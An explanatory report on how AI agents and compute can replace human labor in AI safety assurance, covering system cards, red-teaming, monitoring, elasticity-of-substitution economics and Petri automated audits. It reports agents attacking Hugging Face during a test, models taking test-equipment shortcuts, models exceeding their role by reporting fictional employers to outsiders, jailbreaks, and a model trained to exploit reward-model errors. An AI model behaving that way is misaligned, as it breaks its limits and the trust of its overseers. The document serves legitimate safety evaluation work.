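# Replacing Human Labor with Compute in AI Safety Work

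## What safety assurance involves and why human time has limited it

Safety assurance is the work of producing and judging evidence about whether an AI system is safe enough for a given use. Developers do most of it on their own models, much of it in the weeks before a release, and government institutes, nonprofits and specialist firms add outside checks. The work has long depended on a small number of skilled people who can devise a test, run it and interpret the result. AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human direction, now do part of this work. Where agents can do the work, a developer can buy compute (computing capacity) instead of hiring people. How far compute can replace hiring varies greatly from task to task.

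### From training to release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model on September 3, touches on every stage of the work. Astra is also a demanding case because it was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its policy for severe risks.

Safety assurance starts with testing for dangerous abilities. People choose or write the tasks, build an isolated environment, decide what counts as success and confirm the successes. This testing produces a capability level, which determines how strong the safeguards must be. For Astra, OpenAI's security experts had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, with up to 64 subagents helping. The experts could supervise and validate the work but not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then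 found that the build lacked some of the real product's defenses and sent the model back to try the official release, which took another 12 hours. Their work probably took few hours, but without it the earlier result would have been mistaken for a break of the real browser. An outside firm, Irregular, ran its own tests. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had to weigh these results against each other before choosing a level.

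Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults before others do. A red-teamer looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and gives engineers a record of each one so they can reproduce it, patch it and test again. Four private firms attacked Astra through an interface that showed them which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new ones, and the company added defenses against them.

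A behavioral audit tests a model across many simulated situations and measures how often its actions fit a description of bad conduct. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model and had a monitoring model grade the conduct. On matched tasks, Astra drew about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines severity 3 as conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Machines do nearly all of the running and scoring here, but people still write the definitions and scenarios, which can take several rounds. OpenAI "repeatedly revised" one Astra test, in which a simulated message board tempts an agent to leak private information. Anthropic runs a similar automated assessment on its Claude models.

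Monitoring extends safety checks to models in actual use. It relies on transcripts, which record what an agent did and, where available, the reasoning it wrote down. Inside OpenAI, a monitor scans the transcripts of all tool-using work by Astra and pages staff who can stop a job. A similar system for customers can pause or end a conversation by itself. People set the thresholds, answer the alerts and review some of the accounts that the system flags for misuse. They also have to establish how well the monitors work. Subject experts helped validate the deliberately hard examples that OpenAI used to test its misuse monitor for GPT-5.6. The monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases.

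When something goes wrong, investigators work out what the system did, why it did it and whether it could happen again. Their findings can also lead to new controls and tests. In a serious incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the investigation, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its training and test environments and built an evaluation that pairs nearly impossible hacking problems with a tempting shortcut through the test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting. Astra never did, although OpenAI cautions that a zero on two planted targets is limited evidence about anything else.

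All of this feeds a final written judgment. At OpenAI, an internal Safeguards Report went to an advisory group, which made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. Anthropic presents its reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims, including that it is "very unlikely" that severe and pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed. People choose such wording, because tests don't produce it, and they sometimes revise it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

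### How few people do this work

The most recent field-wide estimate, from 2025, was about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, with another 500 or so in non-technical work. The estimate is uncertain because it can miss staff who spend only part of their time on safety, and later revisions have tended to raise the numbers for earlier years. A separate count of full-time safety staff at four large AI developers came to roughly 373, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, and two or three at xAI.

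Teams outside the companies are smaller still. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and the risks they pose, had one staff member spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October, one METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. At forty hours a week per person, they total about 360 hours of skilled work on systems meant to monitor some of the most capable AI agents.

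Money does not look like the tightest constraint at METR. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million well in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Commitments can run over several years, and METR may keep its review teams small for other reasons, such as limits on the access that companies will grant. Still, raising this much while having one or two people carry out reviews suggests that METR is short of suitable people more than money.

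Better models also take more human time to measure. METR evaluates a model partly by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Measuring that time requires paying people to do the tasks. Most of METR's original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, and by late 2025 the leading models could already finish many of them. METR therefore began building longer tasks, which require more human hours per data point.

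The time available for testing has shrunk, at least at OpenAI. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the company began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, and that red-teamers had some version of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in 2024. The GPT-4 figure overstates the testing time because it counts from when recruiting began, not from when the experts got access. OpenAI gave four red-teaming firms access to GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026 and released the model about five weeks later, on July 9. Astra followed eight weeks after that.

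Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Value the Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports that this involved more than 1,000 hours of human red-teaming, about half of one person's working year. The testing found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different requests without a redesign. Around June 10 and 11, claims appeared that new techniques using several agents had got past the safeguards.

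### The two things compute can buy

Developers and evaluators can use AI models as workers, paying for usage to have a model do a job that a person would otherwise do, such as reading logs, writing tests or hunting for flaws. Usage is measured in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word each. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Feeding in a million tokens of transcripts once, around 750,000 words, therefore costs $8, while a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read them. Real jobs cost more than a single pass because agents reread material, reason at length and hand work to copies of themselves, so the comparison with a researcher's hourly pay depends on the task. Outside evaluators now routinely use models this way too. METR accepts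 no funding from AI companies but relies on "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering.

Safety work also uses compute for experiments, which involve running the system under study. An experiment might train a variant of a model, put it through a test suite, or replay 54,000 coding tasks. It needs chip time whether a person or an agent designed it.

OpenAI's figures for Astra show how easily the compute used to run an experiment can be confused with the compute used by the AI workers conducting it. The company estimates that one measured part of its automated red-teaming used 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or a little over eight days on a thousand chips with the capacity of Nvidia's A100. But OpenAI counted only the running of the model under attack, and left out the models that invented the attacks and those that assisted them. Because the Astra figure is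 explicitly partial, comparing it with the 700,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.6 does not show that automated testing declined.

Spending compute on AI workers relieves a different shortage from spending it on experiments. AI workers replace human time, while experiments are more like a material that researchers, human or AI, use up. A team with idle chips and nobody free to write tests gains a lot from AI workers, but a team that already has more ideas than its chips can test gains little, and its AI workers may compete with its experiments for the same hardware. How easily compute can replace labor, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution, therefore depends partly on whether a team is short of labor or compute.

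### Three questions for any safety task

Whether money spent on compute can expand a given piece of safety work comes down to three questions:

- Can an agent do the task?
- Can someone check the output for less than it costs to produce?
- Does adding compute keep adding useful output?

A task that passes all three is compute-purchasable, meaning that more compute can increase its output at acceptable quality without more human hours. A task is labor-limited if its output grows only when skilled people spend more hours on it.

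Evidence on whether agents can do a task is now plentiful, and much of it is favorable. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. In six of the tasks, which concerned alignment auditing, the model had to rediscover misconduct or a faulty training environment without a hint about what to look for. Astra scored 78% on the whole set, which is good enough to be useful, but a person still has to find out which answers are wrong.

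Safety assurance takes more work when results are harder to check. In ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, the target machine holds a freshly generated secret string, and an agent that returns the string has broken in. Comparing two strings takes almost no effort, but an agent can reach the secret by a route the designers didn't intend, so the benchmark adds an AI judge to confirm that the attack used the right flaw. On another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI concluded that the public grader could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, so it assigned another agent to audit each solution. These checks use additional compute, and someone has to decide whether to trust the auditor. A claim such as "very unlikely" can't be checked by matching a string.

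If each independent attempt to break a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* attempts find at least one break with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.5%, ten attempts find a break about 5% of the time and a thousand do so over 99% of the time, so in this ideal case, using compute to run more attempts keeps raising the chance of finding a break. Real attempts are seldom independent, however. A thousand runs of one search method share its blind spots, and past some point additional runs mostly repeat what earlier runs found.

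Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI used its 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, and after further fixes the success rate of the best one fell from 10% to zero. But testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of their testing, often within hours. They had generous access, including the exact wording of the policies and the monitor's reasoning, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary attacker would succeed. Still, it suggests that a different approach would have been more useful than another 100,000 GPU-hours of the same search.

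The answers can also change quickly. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol search hardened software for serious flaws over several days, along many parallel lines. The model produced plenty of leads but no complete attack. OpenAI said the main bottleneck was judging which leads to pursue in depth, not the breadth of the search. Less than two months later, it reported that Astra, in a similar though not identical test, had chosen its own leads and completed working attacks on a browser and a kernel, while experts only supervised and validated the work.

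## How economists measure whether compute can replace labor

Astra can choose which leads to pursue, a task that GPT-5.6 Sol could not do. Economists describe automation as a series of such steps, in which machines take over a job's tasks one at a time. The gain in total output then depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

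### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) modeled technical progress as a series of inventions, each of which lets a machine do something that workers did before. In his model, firms adopt an invention only where wages are high enough to make the machine cheaper. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) found that computers replaced people in routine work, which follows explicit rules, and complemented them in problem-solving and complex communication. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) added that the economy creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, so automation need not shrink the total amount of human work.

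Earlier models treated the economy as one stock of capital working with one or two kinds of labor. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the same technology can replace workers in one firm and complement them in another, depending on how each firm organizes its tasks. A single economy-wide elasticity can't capture this difference. Both effects can also occur within a safety team, where an agent that reads logs might replace the contractor who read them but create more work for the investigator who judges what it flags.

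In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones applied the task-based view to research. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, and gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person. The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and how much a weak result on one task reduces the overall result.

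### The production function and σ

A production function is a formula that converts quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Most work on AI and research uses the constant-elasticity form. For safety assurance with two inputs, search (*S*) and judgment (*J*), it is

Y = [a·S^ρ + (1 − a)·J^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is the amount of assurance and *a* is the weight on search. Search means trying to find faults, and judgment means deciding which findings are real and what they imply.

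Formally, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing team changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If search becomes 10% cheaper relative to judgment, a team with σ = 0.5 will use about 5% more search per unit of judgment, and a team with σ = 2 about 20% more. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. At σ = 1, the formula simplifies to Cobb-Douglas, Y = S^a · J^(1 − a).

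Suppose search and judgment have equal weight (*a* = ½) and both start at 1, so output is also 1. AI agents then increase search 100-fold while judgment stays at 1.

| σ | ρ | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | (½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1)^(−1) = 1/0.505 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 100^½ × 1^½ | 10 |
| 2 | ½ | (½ × 10 + ½ × 1)² = 5.5² | 30.25 |

The same hundredfold increase in search therefore raises assurance about 2-fold, 10-fold or 30-fold, depending on σ. At σ = 0.5, further search would add almost nothing, because even unlimited search could only double assurance. There is a ceiling like this whenever σ is below 1, and with equal weights it is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the starting level. For these values of σ, judgment also accounts for a growing share of the cost as search gets cheaper. At σ = 1 and above, there is no ceiling.

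The example is a little too pessimistic for a team whose members can do both jobs. If they used to spend half their time searching and now spend all of it judging, judgment doubles and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises from 2 to 4. The ceiling doesn't rise if the people who did the searching lack the skill to judge, which may well be true of contractors who read logs.

Jones finds that the ceiling depends heavily on the range of tasks machines can do. He writes θ for ρ, and much of his analysis uses θ = −1, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. About a third of research spending in official statistics goes to things other than labor. Jones calculates that if these non-labor inputs became infinitely productive, the rate of progress would rise only 2.25-fold. If half of them were AI and the rest were things such as microscopes and buildings, making only the AI infinitely productive would raise it 1.44-fold.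 The ceiling is much higher if machines also take over human tasks. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of the tasks that people now do permits a 4-fold acceleration, and automating 90% permits a 225-fold one.

### Three different elasticities

Writers on AI use σ for at least three pairs of inputs:

- experiment compute and thinking labor, where σ shows how well careful thought makes up for running fewer experiments
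- one task and another, where σ shows how well extra search makes up for scarce judgment
- AI workers and humans within one task, where σ shows how well an agent can stand in for a person reading the same transcript

An estimate of how well one input replaces another is weak evidence about other pairs of inputs. An agent could perfectly replace a human log reader even though log reading is a poor replacement for judgment, and the laboratory could still be short of chips for experiments.

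Economists usually assume, rather than measure, how well AI workers can substitute for humans within a task. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), a model of how AI agents affect national income, treats agents and people as perfect substitutes in every task that agents can do. It includes a separate elasticity between tasks but doesn't estimate it empirically. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to measuring substitution within a task. It calculates what share of a task's human labor a model can replace as the developer spends more on the model. For sorting items into two classes, the share rises from 80.4% with a small-scale model to 91.1% with a medium-scale one, and returns to further inputs diminish throughout. Because these figures are replacement shares, they can't be used as σ in the formula above.

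The elasticities are easy to confuse, partly because the elasticity between tasks can also be the elasticity between AI and human labor in a whole laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that AI and human labor are perfect substitutes in any task AI can perform, and that the tasks themselves are complements. If a laboratory assigns its people and compute optimally and AI labor is plentiful enough, total output follows a constant-elasticity formula in AI labor and human labor, with σ equal to the elasticity between tasks. AI labor can thus be a perfect substitute for human labor in each automated task and a complement to it in the laboratory as a whole.

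Tadepalli's formula also gives a ceiling on output when AI labor is unlimited. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, output can't exceed (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what people would produce alone. At his baseline of σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90% of them. Even when tasks substitute poorly for one another, automating more of the last human tasks raises the ceiling substantially.

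### Whitfill and Wu: four AI companies, two opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate of σ between research compute and labor at leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems that improve AI could set off a runaway acceleration without more chips. If compute and labor are complements, a fixed stock of chips would eventually limit that acceleration.

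Their method infers σ from how companies respond to prices. For a company that minimizes its costs, the formula implies

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. The slope of this line is σ. If compute per employee rises by more than 1% whenever wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the two are substitutes.

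Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Their only source for research compute was a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

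Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for their uncertainty about the data. That value would make compute and labor strong substitutes. But raw compute may be the wrong input to measure, because as the largest models grow, the experiments needed to learn about them may have to grow too. So Whitfill and Wu ran a second version in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data uncertainty. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labor perfect complements.

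The two answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computing power became much cheaper, and companies used much more of it per employee, as one would expect if it were a substitute for labor. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies still devoted a growing share of spending to experiments, as one would expect if experiments were a complement to labor.

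Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Variation | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

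The numbers in parentheses are standard errors, which don't include the allowance for data uncertainty. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but calculating compute prices differently moves the raw-compute estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it. The new estimate is about one standard error from 1, so it no longer shows that compute and labor are substitutes.

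The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a deeper problem. Research compute is always a third of training compute in these data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and the ratio of experiments to staff changes only when headcount does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio of research to training compute varied. Standard errors based on four companies are also unreliable.

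*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), a survey of the field that Whitfill and Wu later wrote with seven other economists, calls the findings inconclusive, which seems right. Even a precise estimate would apply to only part of safety work. It would help predict whether an alignment team could make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments, but not whether agents can replace the team, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labor during the period they study.

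### Borrowing an estimate from manufacturing

Without good data on AI companies, researchers have borrowed estimates from other industries. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between capital and labor in US manufacturing is about 0.7. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of AI in developing economies, cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from the 2021 published version of their paper, but cautions that the range is for traditional capital. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, used the 0.7 figure to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop any acceleration driven by software alone. In the search-and-judgment example, if σ were 0.7, a hundredfold increase in search would increase assurance 3.7-fold, and no amount of additional search could increase it more than about 5-fold.

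In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson calculates that if ρ were −0.4, the rounded manufacturing figure, AI software progress could never exceed about 6 times its present speed, no matter how many AI researchers worked on it or how clever they were. He finds any cap below 10 times implausible, because abundant researchers could optimize every part of the process, run smaller experiments and stop the bad ones early. A washing machine factory offers much less room for such improvements.

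Davidson also gives reasons to distrust the number. In the underlying studies, the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, while forecasts about AI involve changes by factors of thousands or more. The studies measure the effect of adding workers, but not of having workers who think faster or better. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize production around whichever input has become abundant. Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. If ρ is −0.2, the cap is around 30 times the present speed.

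Another objection to a low σ comes from the history of AI research. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, the shortage of labor should by now have made extra chips nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying them. The objection is much weaker if the input that matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown nearly as much. But Davidson argues that this number has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress, which suggests that researchers can learn a lot from smaller experiments.

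Other data provide some support for treating computers differently from machinery in general. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, split capital into types and found that information technology and intellectual property together substitute for labor, while traditional capital complements it. When he combined the types, σ was below 1 but rising over time. An aggregate estimate such as Oberfield and Raval's could therefore be much lower than σ for the kind of capital that matters here.

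Davidson gives better reasons to doubt the manufacturing figure than to accept his own, which rests largely on conversations with researchers about what they could do with abundant help. Some of his arguments also apply poorly to safety assurance. A researcher short of compute can often experiment on a smaller model, but an evaluator deciding whether a particular model is safe must test that model. Davidson also notes that AI developers need only one of several routes to progress to work. An evaluator is closer to needing every check to work, because missing one serious fault can invalidate a conclusion that the model is safe.

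Models of AI still often use manufacturing-style estimates. Tadepalli reports that such models set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on aggregate estimates for capital and labor. He uses 0.61, from a model by Epoch AI, and allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. Nobody obtained these numbers by observing how well one research task substitutes for another.

Jones cites an estimate that does come from research. In 2019, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields, using differences in the make-up of teams to see how individual contributions combine. In the median field, θ was about −1, so σ was about 0.5, and σ was below 1 in every field. Because the study compared teams of people, applying its result to machines requires assuming that a weak machine contribution holds back a project in the same way as a weak human one.

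### METR's uplift calculator

In 2026 Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked how much more research this represents. His calculation uses the elasticity between coding and everything else a researcher does. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on each, that AI speeds up only the coding, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

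With σ = 1, total research output per person rises by a factor of 8^½, or 2.83. The value of σ matters much less here than in the search-and-judgment example. In METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an interactive calculator built on Kwa's note, the result stays within 3% of 2.83 for any σ between 0.5 and 2.

Kwa starts from the amount of code produced, which already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If coding and other work are complements, researchers whose coding speeds up will shift their hours to the other work. At σ = 0.5 they would spend only 17% of their time coding, so to produce 8 times as much code they must write it 23 times as fast. That speedup frees many hours for everything else. At σ = 2 they would spend 83% of their time coding and would need a speedup of only 4.8. The two effects nearly cancel out when output has grown by about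 7.4 times (*e*²), which happens to be close to 8.

This coincidence won't help with tasks that agents expand much further. If the amount of search grew 100-fold, Kwa's formulas would give an overall gain of 3.8 at σ = 0.5, 10 at σ = 1 and 26 at σ = 2. The gain at σ = 0.5 is larger than in the earlier example because here researchers can move time from search to judgment.

Kwa's estimate also depends on whether 8 times as much code has 8 times the value. AI may write more lines for the same function, and people may use it to produce code they would not have bothered to write by hand. The gain falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 after accounting for AI helping less with high-stakes code, and to around 2 after a rough correction for wordiness. Kwa settles on about 2.5. The whole research program would speed up by less than that, because research needs compute as well as labor.

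In an earlier note, METR (2026) gave an example of how the choice of what to count affects such figures. An engineer splits an eight-hour day between four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time per code change, and the engineer produces four documents and eight code changes. The original day's work would now take six hours, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the true gain in value lies between the two. The gap can become very wide when AI makes a task extremely quick, and METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks people do only because they have become so quick. Ten thousand extra simulated audits that nobody would otherwise have run could easily be Cadillac tasks.

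### What is known about safety work

No one has published an estimate of any of the three elasticities for safety work. The available numbers come from factories, scientific teams, AI companies' spending on chips and staff, and assumptions about how programmers use their time.

Jones suggests asking whether failure at one essential task ruins the whole result. If it does, σ can't be above 1. Assurance seems to fit this description, because it takes search to find suspicious transcripts and judgment to tell which ones matter, and no amount of one is useful without the other. Two methods of search might well be substitutes, however. A monitor can catch some of the same faults as a red-teamer, so a team can partly make up for doing less of one by doing more of the other.

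An experiment could directly estimate σ for search and judgment. Jones recommends varying the inputs to individual tasks and observing the final result, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials for AI research. For safety, researchers could plant known flaws in a set of models and ask several teams to find and correctly explain them. Every team would have the same number of expert hours, but some would get ten times as much agent search. If search and judgment have equal weights and no expert time moves from search to judgment, the teams with more search should correctly explain about 1.8 times as many flaws at σ = 0.5, 3.2 times as many at σ = 1 and 4.3 times as many at σ = 2. A moderate number of teams should be enough to detect differences that large. Planting the flaws also prevents a team from looking productive just because it generated many reports.

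An easier method would use time records. In Kwa's model, the ratio of time spent on the faster task to time spent on everything else changes by a factor of g^(σ − 1), where *g* is the speedup per hour. If agents make a team 20 times as fast at reading transcripts, and the share of its time spent reading falls from 50% to 20%, the ratio of reading time to other time drops from 1 to 0.25, which implies a σ of about 0.54. This estimate assumes that people allocate their time well, and people who are new to a tool, or who enjoy using it, often don't.

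Evaluators could compare agents with humans within a single task by giving the same transcripts to people, agents and mixed teams at several levels of spending, and scoring them all against known answers. Estimating how far thought can replace experiments in safety research would require several years of data on what safety teams spend on staff and experiment compute, and on the prices they pay. Developers don't publish such figures even for their research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers. Anthropic has made some progress toward a list of tasks by sorting its model research into 378 categories and rating how far each is automated, but Tadepalli notes that it has published only the totals.

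## Red-teaming and behavioral audits run by AI models

Behavioral audits are one of the few kinds of safety work with published prices and success rates, which allows a direct comparison of compute with labor without borrowing a σ from another industry. Petri, an open-source tool that Kai Fronsdal and seven colleagues developed through Anthropic's fellowship program, is a good example because outside researchers have used it and measured its costs. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute relies on it when testing whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer.

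### How a Petri audit works

A person first writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph in plain English that describes a situation and the behavior to look for. For example, the target model might play an assistant at a fictional company and be asked to summarize documents for a meeting, with evidence of wrongdoing placed deep among them.

An auditor model then plans the test, writes the target's system prompt, sends messages as the user, invents tools, and makes up their results when the target uses them. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. The default limit is 30 turns, and many seeds run at the same time.

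When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and awareness of being tested. It explains each score and cites specific messages. Researchers then sort the transcripts by score and read the worst ones.

Without a tool like Petri, researchers have to build each test environment, run the model in it, read the transcripts and combine the results themselves. Petri automates these four steps, while people still form the hypothesis, design the scenario and revise it. Anthropic estimates that testing a new hypothesis with Petri takes "only minutes of hands-on effort".

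Automated audits save the most labor when researchers want to run many variations of a test. During Petri's first trial, on 14 models and 111 seeds, Anthropic's researchers noticed models trying to report their fictional employers' wrongdoing to outsiders. They then tested seven models under five versions of the scenario, changing one feature at a time. Models reported less often when they had less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not complicit, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy, which suggests they were partly following a familiar kind of story. Petri ran all 35 combinations, but people had to spot the pattern and decide what to vary.

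### The work that remains for people

Writing seeds still takes people many hours. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the developers spent most of their seed-writing time listing possible behaviors and scenarios. They drafted rough seeds for the promising ideas, dropped the redundant ones, tried the rest on a few models, and read the transcripts to check whether the auditor had done what they intended. The second version added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. The developers also reviewed the old seeds by hand because vague wording had led the auditor to fill in implausible details.

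A finished seed can be used on any number of models. Anthropic ran all 181 seeds with two auditors, which produced 362 transcripts for each target, and had three judges score every transcript. Testing another model this way takes more compute but no more seed-writing. People still have to replace seeds that have stopped revealing anything, though software can now help. Bloom, a related tool that Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* recommends for measuring a single behavior, generates a set of tests for a behavior that a researcher chooses.

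People also have to read transcripts to interpret scores. After Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models scored lower for taking drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the temptations, which now came later and among mundane material, so the lower scores weren't clear evidence of better behavior. A failed audit can also look like a good result. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises users to check first whether the auditor got stuck or strayed from its task, because if it did, the target's scores reflect a broken test.

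### What a run costs

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) reports the cost of individual Petri audits. It compares standard audits with a version that uses extra compute to make each step look real. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Target model | Standard audit | More realistic audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.93 | $19.20 |
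| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.44 | $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.53 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.83 | $23.90 |

The figures for realistic audits correct for a flaw in the researchers' software that wasted money on repeated text. They actually spent $30 to $79 per audit. At the standard price, running all 181 seeds once costs $150 to $277 per target. This typically takes a few hours and is usually limited by how many requests the model's provider will accept.

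None of these prices include the judge, which can cost as much as a standard audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues estimate that re-scoring their transcripts with two stronger judges cost $9,000 to $17,000, or roughly $1.20 to $2.30 for each of about 7,300 audits. Cheaper judging is possible, but the error rates below suggest that its mistakes can outweigh the savings.

The auditor uses most of the tokens because it rereads the growing conversation and plans its next step on every turn. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found in *When No Benchmark Exists* that the auditor used 65% of Petri's tokens, the judge 19% and the target 15%.

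Agents can also look for faults in the tests themselves at a similar price. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that checking six benchmarks with Claude Opus 4.7 cost an average of $0.40 to $0.80 per task. At that rate, checking a 500-task benchmark would cost about $200 to $400.

### People and agents looking for the same flaw

These prices matter only if agents find the problems that people would find. In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. The model first learned about errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then learned to exploit some of those errors. It then did whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

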